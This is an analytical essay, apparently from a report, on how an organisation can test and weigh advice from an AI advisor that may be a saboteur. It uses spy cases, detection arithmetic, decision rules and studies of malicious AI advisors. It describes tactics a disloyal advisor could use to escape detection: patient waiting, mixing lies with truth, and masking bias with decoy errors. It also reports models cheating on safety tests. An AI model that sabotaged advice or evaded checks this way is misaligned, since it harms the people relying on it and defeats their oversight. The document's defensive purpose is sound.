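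Affection can have the same effect without any selfish motive. Begoum observed that a case officer may find his agent "a wonderful fellow" and confide in him, which helps a double agent learn what the service knows. He also noted that many willing double agents resemble confidence tricksters, who are calm, intelligent and good with words. An AI advisor can be patient, agreeable and articulate, and staff who talk to it every day may come to trust it for those qualities rather than for its advice.

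The British trusted the Cambridge spies partly because of their social background. Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer, knew that Philby had been a communist sympathiser and asked Philby's father, an old acquaintance, about it. The father called it youthful folly. Norton-Taylor, in a 2026 review of Senior's book *Stalin's Apostles*, writes that senior officials could not believe that Cambridge graduates would betray their country. Moscow, however, distrusted the five because Britain had employed them despite their communist past.

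### The Israeli concept of 1973

Trusting an assumption can be as dangerous as trusting a person. Before October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it could match Israel's air power, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the concept".

Israeli analysts had sensibly concluded that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft it wanted. Ashraf Marwan, an aide to the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat who secretly worked for Israel, had supplied documents that supported this conclusion. But in late 1972 Sadat decided to go to war without waiting for the aircraft, and the analysts did not revise their view. During an alarm in the spring of 1973, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, predicted that there would be no war. The army took expensive precautions, no attack came, and people trusted Zeira's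 judgment more afterward.

That autumn, Egypt and Syria moved large forces toward the front. Israeli analysts attributed the Egyptian movements to an exercise and the Syrian ones to fear of an Israeli attack. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote in early October that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the warning on. The families of Soviet advisers then began to leave both countries, which an exercise could not easily explain. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, treated the concept as a central cause of the failure.

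Graves uses the case to argue that AI advice can mislead even when the data are good, because a trusted frame makes contrary evidence look unimportant. Even a loyal AI advisor could supply such a frame to a ministry. If the advisor has assumed in its memos for years that gas suppliers never default, staff may dismiss news of a late payment without checking it.

Officials who believe the advisor is loyal may find an innocent explanation for each odd memo. Suppose five independent oddities are each twice as likely from a saboteur as from a loyal advisor. Each is weak evidence alone, but together they multiply the odds of sabotage by 2⁵ = 32, which raises a 1% chance to about 24%. Begoum recommended rereading the whole case file periodically, because later information can change the meaning of facts that an officer had ignored or misread. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence gave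 a small unit the job of arguing against its prevailing assessments. A similar unit could do this rereading for a ministry, but it will have little effect if officials treat its objections as routine.

### How much a positive test means

Officials who look hard for sabotage can easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose 1% of AI advisors are saboteurs, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of loyal advisors. Among 10,000 advisors, 100 are saboteurs and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 loyal ones. The chance that a flagged advisor is a saboteur is therefore:

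90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

False alarms outnumber true ones because loyal advisors are so much more common than saboteurs. People often expect the chance that an advisor who fails the test is a saboteur to be near 90%, because they confuse it with the chance that a saboteur fails the test.

A second test can help greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If it also has the same error rates, then among the advisors that failed the first test, it will flag 81 of the 90 saboteurs but only about 25 of the 495 loyal advisors. About 77% of the advisors that fail both tests will be saboteurs.

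| Rule for raising the alarm | Saboteurs flagged (of 100) | Loyal advisors flagged (of 9,900) | Chance a flagged advisor is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Fails both of two independent tests | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Fails either of two independent tests | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Fails both of two tests with identical errors | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The errors of real tests are usually correlated but not identical. A probe and an AI reviewer might both flag an honest memo because it discusses bluffing. If the second test flags half of the loyal advisors that failed the first, an advisor that fails both has only about a 25% chance of being a saboteur. A ministry should choose a second test that would err for different reasons. For instance, it could follow a suspicious probe result with pairs of memos that differ only in the beneficiary's name.

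The rule should also depend on what happens after an alarm. A ministry can flag any advisor that fails either test, and accept many false alarms, if it is only deciding which advisors to examine further. It should demand much stronger evidence before accusing a developer or discarding years of advice.

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody knows how common saboteurs are. If the figure were one in 1,000, a single failed test would mean less than a 2% chance of sabotage. If a ministry already had specific reasons to put the chance of sabotage at 20%, the same result would raise it to about 82%.

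The US National Research Council applied similar arithmetic to spies in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of whom were spies, and a polygraph test that was fairly accurate. Changing the test's threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If examiners set it to catch eight of the ten spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would fail too, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it so that only about 40 people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

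### Sabotage, incompetence and corner-cutting

Many tests detect bad behaviour but not its cause, and models often behave badly for reasons unrelated to disloyalty. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where it publishes the results of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

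One dishonest act is weak evidence of sabotage. A model that cheated independently in 4.1% of tasks would have an 88% chance of cheating at least once in 50 tasks. At 0.8%, the chance would still be 33%. The 4.1% and 0.8% rates come from Gray Swan's own tests and may not carry over to policy memos. A ministry that treated any cheating as proof of disloyalty would soon dismiss most loyal advisors, and reviewers who expect sabotage are prone to see it in ordinary mistakes.

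Sabotage is also harder to detect in an advisor that often cheats anyway. Suppose sabotage adds five percentage points to an advisor's normal rate of cheating. With the error rates used earlier for outcomes, a ministry that could recognise every instance of cheating would need about 50 tasks to notice the increase if the normal rate were 0.8%, but about 600 if it were 50.9%.

Three features help to distinguish the causes of faulty advice: whether the faults favour one party, whether they appear only on certain subjects, and whether they change when someone else would benefit.

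| Cause | Direction | Where faults appear | If the beneficiary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Mixed, or a lean that stays the same | Mostly on hard questions | Little change |
| Corner-cutting | Toward whatever looks finished | Mostly where work is long or checks are weak | Little change |
| Sabotage | Toward one party's interests | Mostly where those interests are at stake | The faults move or disappear |

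An advisor's omissions can mostly favour one company even if the advisor isn't sabotaging its advice. Suppose the ministry finds 12 important omissions in memos about the supplier Norgas, and 10 of them favour Norgas. If each omission were equally likely to help or hurt the company, 10 or more would favour it only about 2% of the time. But companies tend to put bad news in annexes, so an advisor that skips annexes to save effort will miss mostly bad news, and its omissions will favour whichever company wrote the documents.

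The ministry can check whether the advisor is favoring Norgas by comparing how often it misses bad news in different suppliers' files. Suppose 40 Norgas files contain bad news in an annex, and the advisor misses it in ten of them (25%). If it also misses 40 of 160 similar items in other suppliers' files (again 25%), the cause is probably corner-cutting. If it misses only four of the 160 (2.5%), it evidently can read annexes, and it fails to use them mainly when using them would hurt Norgas. Staff should still check that the Norgas files are not longer or harder to read, and then repeat the comparison with the suppliers' names swapped.

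A saboteur may try to blur these differences by making harmless mistakes on other subjects, or by spoiling advice only on questions that honest advisors also find hard. But extra mistakes make it look less competent, so a ministry may replace it.

The cause determines which past advice the ministry has to reopen. If the advisor skips annexes, staff should recheck memos that relied on long documents, whichever company they concerned. If it favours Norgas, they should recheck every decision in which Norgas had an interest, even if the memo looked thorough.

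## How far to follow advice that has not been cleared

A principal often has to make a decision before tests have settled whether the advisor is loyal. Suppose the energy ministry has combined its test results and still sees a 20% chance that its advisor is a saboteur. The supplier wants an answer on the gas contract by Friday, and the advisor recommends signing. The ministry can follow the advice, ignore it or give it limited weight.

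Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, analysed mathematically how far a principal should follow such advice. They assume the advisor tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. The principal looks for the rule that works best if a disloyal advisor says whatever would do the most harm.

### Follow or ignore

In the simplest case, the supplier either will or won't cut its price in spring, and both are equally likely. The advisor knows which, and the ministry scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Let p be the chance that the advisor is loyal. A loyal advisor always leads the ministry to the right choice, and a saboteur always leads it to the wrong one:

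Following the advice: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Ignoring the advice: 1/2

Following is better only if p is above one half. At 80%, the ministry would choose correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%.

Even if the advisor is probably disloyal, the ministry can't rely on doing the opposite of what it recommends, because a saboteur that expected this would tell the truth and the ministry would be wrong every time. A saboteur can also make the advice worthless by mixing lies with truth. If p, the probability that the advisor is loyal, is 40% and a saboteur lies five times out of six, the advice is right half the time.

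Real decisions seldom have such even stakes. Suppose that, compared with waiting, signing saves €10 million in half of all cases and costs €30 million in the other half. Without advice, the ministry should wait. With a loyal advisor, it would sign only the good contracts and gain €5 million on average. With a saboteur, it would sign only the bad ones and lose €15 million on average. If p is the probability that the advisor is loyal, following the advice therefore beats waiting only if 5p is greater than 15(1 − p), or p is above 75%. At 80%, the ministry gains €1 million on average.

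### Trusting advice within limits

Dworczak and Smolin prove that when the principal has only two options and no information of its own, the best rule is almost always to trust the advisor completely or not at all. A principal with its own information can do better than either by taking reports within a trusted range at face value and treating more extreme reports as if they lay at the edge of that range.

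Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to order more tests for a patient. The doctor has interviewed the patient, and an AI has examined an x-ray. Each arrives separately at a probability that the patient is ill, and every probability is equally likely to come up. A needless test is as bad as a missed illness. The lower edge of the trusted range is then:

[√((1 − p)(1 + 2p)) − (1 − p)] / 2p

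The upper edge is the same distance from 100%.

| Chance that the AI is loyal | Trusted range | How the doctor should treat a report of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | Ignore it |
| 60% | 45–55% | As 55% |
| 75% | 36–64% | As 64% |
| 90% | 24–76% | As 76% |
| 99% | 8–92% | As 92% |

Suppose the doctor puts the probability of illness at 20% and the AI reports 95%. If the doctor trusted the AI fully, the combined probability would be 83%, and the doctor would order the tests. If the AI has only a 75% chance of being loyal, the doctor treats its report as 64%. That lowers the combined probability to 31%, so the doctor doesn't order the tests. If the doctor's initial estimate were 40%, the same report would be enough to justify them. Under this rule, the AI can change the doctor's decision only when it was already close.

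The rule limits extreme reports because a saboteur could do the most harm with them if the doctor acted on them, while a loyal AI makes them only occasionally. The range also depends on which mistake is worse. If missing an illness is worse than ordering a needless test, the doctor should trust high reports more and low ones less. Similarly, a ministry that fears a supplier's collapse more than a missed bargain should be more sceptical of reassurance than of warnings.

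Dworczak and Smolin recommend fixing such a rule in advance instead of judging each piece of advice as it comes. The principal can scale back an extreme recommendation, and can also send it for more tests, a second reading or explicit human approval.

### Choices with many options

Advice can be useful even when the advisor is probably disloyal, if there are many possible answers. Suppose one of ten suppliers offers a good deal and the other nine are equally poor. If the ministry guesses, it will pick the good one 10% of the time. If it follows an advisor that has a 30% chance of being loyal, it will be right at least 30% of the time, even if a disloyal advisor would always name a poor supplier. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the minimum chance of loyalty needed for advice to be useful lies between one half and one divided by the number of possible states of the world, depending on what the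 advisor knows.

The lower figure applies only if the principal can respond in many ways. If the ministry can only sign or refuse, and knows nothing itself, the minimum chance of loyalty is never below one half. Some wrong answers may also cost more than others. If one of the ten suppliers would go bankrupt and cost the ministry five times what the right one would earn it, a saboteur would recommend that supplier. Following the advice would then be better than buying nothing only if the chance of loyalty were above 83%.

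A ministry with growing doubts about its advisor can stop trusting it with one kind of decision at a time. Fudenberg and Liang find that the ministry should start with decisions where it already has a good idea of the right answer. If 90% of small maintenance contracts are good value and the stakes are even, the ministry needs to be 90% sure of the advisor before letting it decide them, compared with 50% if only half the contracts are good value.

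### What the ministry does not know

All these rules require the principal to know how likely the advisor is to be loyal, which tests do not measure precisely. If the ministry estimates this probability at 70% to 90%, it cannot tell whether the advisor meets the 75% needed for the gas contract. A cautious ministry would use the lower figure and wait. The estimate must also apply to the kind of decision being made.

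Preparing for the worst case may make the ministry too cautious, because an advisor that secretly favours Norgas would steer it towards buying from Norgas but have no reason to spoil its other advice. The rule is not cautious enough in another respect. It covers only what the advisor reports about a fixed set of possibilities, so it offers no protection if the memo leaves out the two-year contract.

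Dworczak and Smolin also assume that the advisor cannot see the principal's private information, and they note that the principal would never gain by revealing it. The ministry should therefore keep its own estimate out of the files the advisor reads.

### Starting small

A principal can also start by following the advisor on minor decisions and raise the stakes as it proves itself. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, study a manager who chooses how much responsibility to give a new employee, who may be someone who will betray the manager sooner or later. When responsibility grows slowly, such employees betray early, while they can do little damage, instead of waiting as they would if it grew quickly. If the increase is slow enough, the manager can build lasting cooperation with a good employee no matter how common bad ones are. *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches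 a similar conclusion for partners who doubt each other.

Suppose a saboteur loses nothing by giving good advice for now, but may be replaced before the next decision. If it has an 80% chance of still being in place, it gains by waiting only if the next stake is more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the present one, so the ministry can raise the stakes by up to 25% at a time without giving it a reason to wait. The table shows how many such increases the ministry would need to go from €1 million to €100 million.

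| Chance of still being in place at the next decision | Largest safe increase | Increases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 7 |
| 80% | 25% | 21 |
| 95% | 5.3% | 90 |
| 99% | 1% | 459 |
| 100% | None | Impossible |

Starting small therefore exposes an impatient saboteur while little is at stake, but it does nothing against a perfectly patient one, like the enemy in Sobel's model that waits for the round that matters. The ministry could make waiting riskier by replacing its advisors at random. This works only if the replacement isn't disloyal too, because a saboteur loses nothing by waiting if the next version of the same model will carry on its work.

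The method also depends on the principal noticing a betrayal. In Hua and Watson's model, the manager notices it at once and ends the relationship. A ministry learns very little from one bad outcome, so it should start with decisions that experts can grade soon afterwards.

Caution means giving up some gains even when it works. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) reports experiments in which one player repeatedly decided how far to trust another. In the basic version, the first player earned 24 points a round by refusing to trust. Full trust earned 56 points if the partner was honest and nothing if the partner cheated, while the lowest level of trust earned 32 points with an honest partner and 20 with a cheating one. Each round spent testing an honest partner at the lowest level therefore earned the first player 24 points less than full trust would have.

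The researchers compared games that allowed partial trust with games that allowed only full trust or none. Partial trust raised the players' joint earnings in one of four comparisons and made no difference or lowered them in the other three. In the comparison where it helped, some partners always cheated and trust paid relatively little. A ministry cares about its own results, so joint earnings are not quite the right measure for it. In theory, the option of starting small never hurts the player who has it.

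### Decisions that can be reversed

The ministry can follow doubtful advice more safely if it can change its mind later. Suppose the supplier offers a break clause that reduces the savings from a good contract from €10 million to €8 million and the cost of a bad one from €30 million to €10 million. Following the advice is then worthwhile if the advisor is at least 56% likely to be loyal, instead of 75%. If the advisor is 80% likely to be loyal, the clause raises the ministry's average gain from €2 million to €4.4 million. The clause is worth having unless the ministry is more than 91% sure that the advisor is loyal.

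But a break clause helps only if the ministry finds out in time that the contract is bad. If the ministry asks the same advisor whether to use the clause, a sabotaging advisor can mislead it again, so someone else should look for signs that the contract is bad. Waiting to sign can also be irreversible, if the supplier withdraws its offer.

### Whether AI systems reject malicious advice

A ministry might let a second AI decide how much of the advice to accept. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six recent models could resist a malicious advisor. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best of several online offers while avoiding a scam, or pick the one code change that safely repaired a flaw. The advisor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead.

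| Task | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online offers | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code changes | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Models that did well alone were not significantly better at resisting bad advice. Yet the models could recognise bad advice when asked to rate it. On a scale from −1 (works against the goal) to +1 (the best possible step), they rated malicious recommendations −0.47 on average and good ones +0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the advisor too readily instead of using their own judgment. The study used only 24 different tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

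The researchers then built a rule that makes the model use that judgment. It keeps a trust score, T, which starts at 0.5, and works in three steps:

1. One instance of the model rates the recommended action, v, without seeing the advisor's arguments.
2. The rule calculates how likely the advisor is to be helpful, H, and moves the trust score part of the way toward it.
3. Another instance chooses an action without seeing the advice. If the two actions differ, the rule follows the advisor only if the trust score is higher than the model's usual success rate without advice.

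The calculation in the second step is:

H = T(1 + v) / [T(1 + v) + (1 − T)(1 − v)]

New T = T + ½ × |v| × (H − T)

A rating of −0.5 lowers the trust score from 0.5 to 0.44, and a rating of +0.8 raises it to 0.66. If the model succeeds 70% of the time without advice, the rule rejects the advice in both cases. For a single decision, the rule would accept only advice rated about +0.9 or higher.

This strict rule protected the models from bad advice but wasted much of the good advice. It raised success under malicious advice from 30.6% to 66.9% and lowered success under good advice from 91.1% to 73.9%. A simple warning that the advisor might be manipulative raised success under malicious advice by only 18 points and lowered success under good advice by almost as much.

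The rule's value depends on how likely the advisor is to be disloyal. If the chance is 20%, a model would succeed 0.8 × 91.1% + 0.2 × 30.6% = 79% of the time without the rule and 72.5% of the time with it, which is barely better than having no advisor. The rule improves the success rate only if the chance of disloyalty is above about 32%, and above about 39% the model would do better to ignore the advisor. These figures count every failure equally, so a ministry facing a ruinous mistake could sensibly use the rule at a lower level of suspicion.

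The rule also fails if the model can't judge the recommended action. In an extra test with a box-moving puzzle, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning worked better than the rule. Subtly sabotaged strategic advice would probably be harder to judge than a link to a virus.

### Keeping a record for a damage review

If the ministry follows advice before it has cleared the advisor, it should be able to trace that advice later. Graves wants intelligence agencies to track what each AI system could access, which reports it influenced and how its output changed under pressure. If a system later proves unreliable, the agency can work out which judgments to reopen. The developer can repair the model but can't withdraw an intelligence estimate or know which decisions relied on it.

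For each memo, the ministry could record the version of the advisor, the question, the files as they stood that day, the options presented and the final decision. It should also note which later memos reused its conclusions. Suppose the ministry discovers, after 400 memos, that the advisor has been favouring Norgas. The record might show that 30 memos concerned Norgas and 12 others relied on those 30. Staff could then review those 42 memos first, starting with the decisions they can still change.

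Staff can use the record to find what to re-examine, but not to tell which memos the advisor slanted. To find those, they would have to give the original files to independent experts or another advisor and compare the results. They therefore need to keep the documents the advisor left out as well as those it cited.

### The cost of distrusting a loyal advisor

Discounting an able and loyal advisor also does harm. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that people sensibly rely on financial advisors whose fees they would rather not pay. The paper proves that trusting an AI with every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement between its values and the principal's. But trusting it with one kind of decision can be reasonable despite considerable disagreement, if the AI is more accurate than the principal or can find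 options the principal could not.

Suppose the ministry chooses correctly 60% of the time alone, a loyal advisor is right 90% of the time, and a saboteur is always wrong. If there is an 80% chance that the advisor is loyal, following the advice gives the right choice 72% of the time. A ministry that ignored the advice would therefore expect to make 12 more wrong decisions in every hundred, or 30 more if the advisor was loyal. If the ministry is right 80% of the time alone, it should follow the advice only if the chance of loyalty is above 89%.

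Limiting extreme reports can lead to deaths. Under the cautious rule, the doctor who estimates a 20% chance of illness and hears 95% from the AI doesn't order tests, yet if the AI is loyal, 83 of every 100 such patients are ill. The rule gives the least weight to the reports where a loyal advisor has the most to add, such as a warning that contradicts what the advisor's superiors believe, as Benjamin Siman-Tov's did in 1973.

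A principal can reduce both risks by paying for better evidence. In the gas contract without a break clause, following an advisor that is 80% likely to be loyal gains the ministry €1 million on average. If the ministry could first find out for certain whether the advisor was loyal, its average gain would rise to €4 million, so a perfect test would be worth up to €3 million for this decision alone. An audit that caught 58% of saboteurs and never accused a loyal advisor would be worth about €1.7 million. But if the supplier would withdraw its offer before the audit finished, the ministry would do better to follow the advice now.
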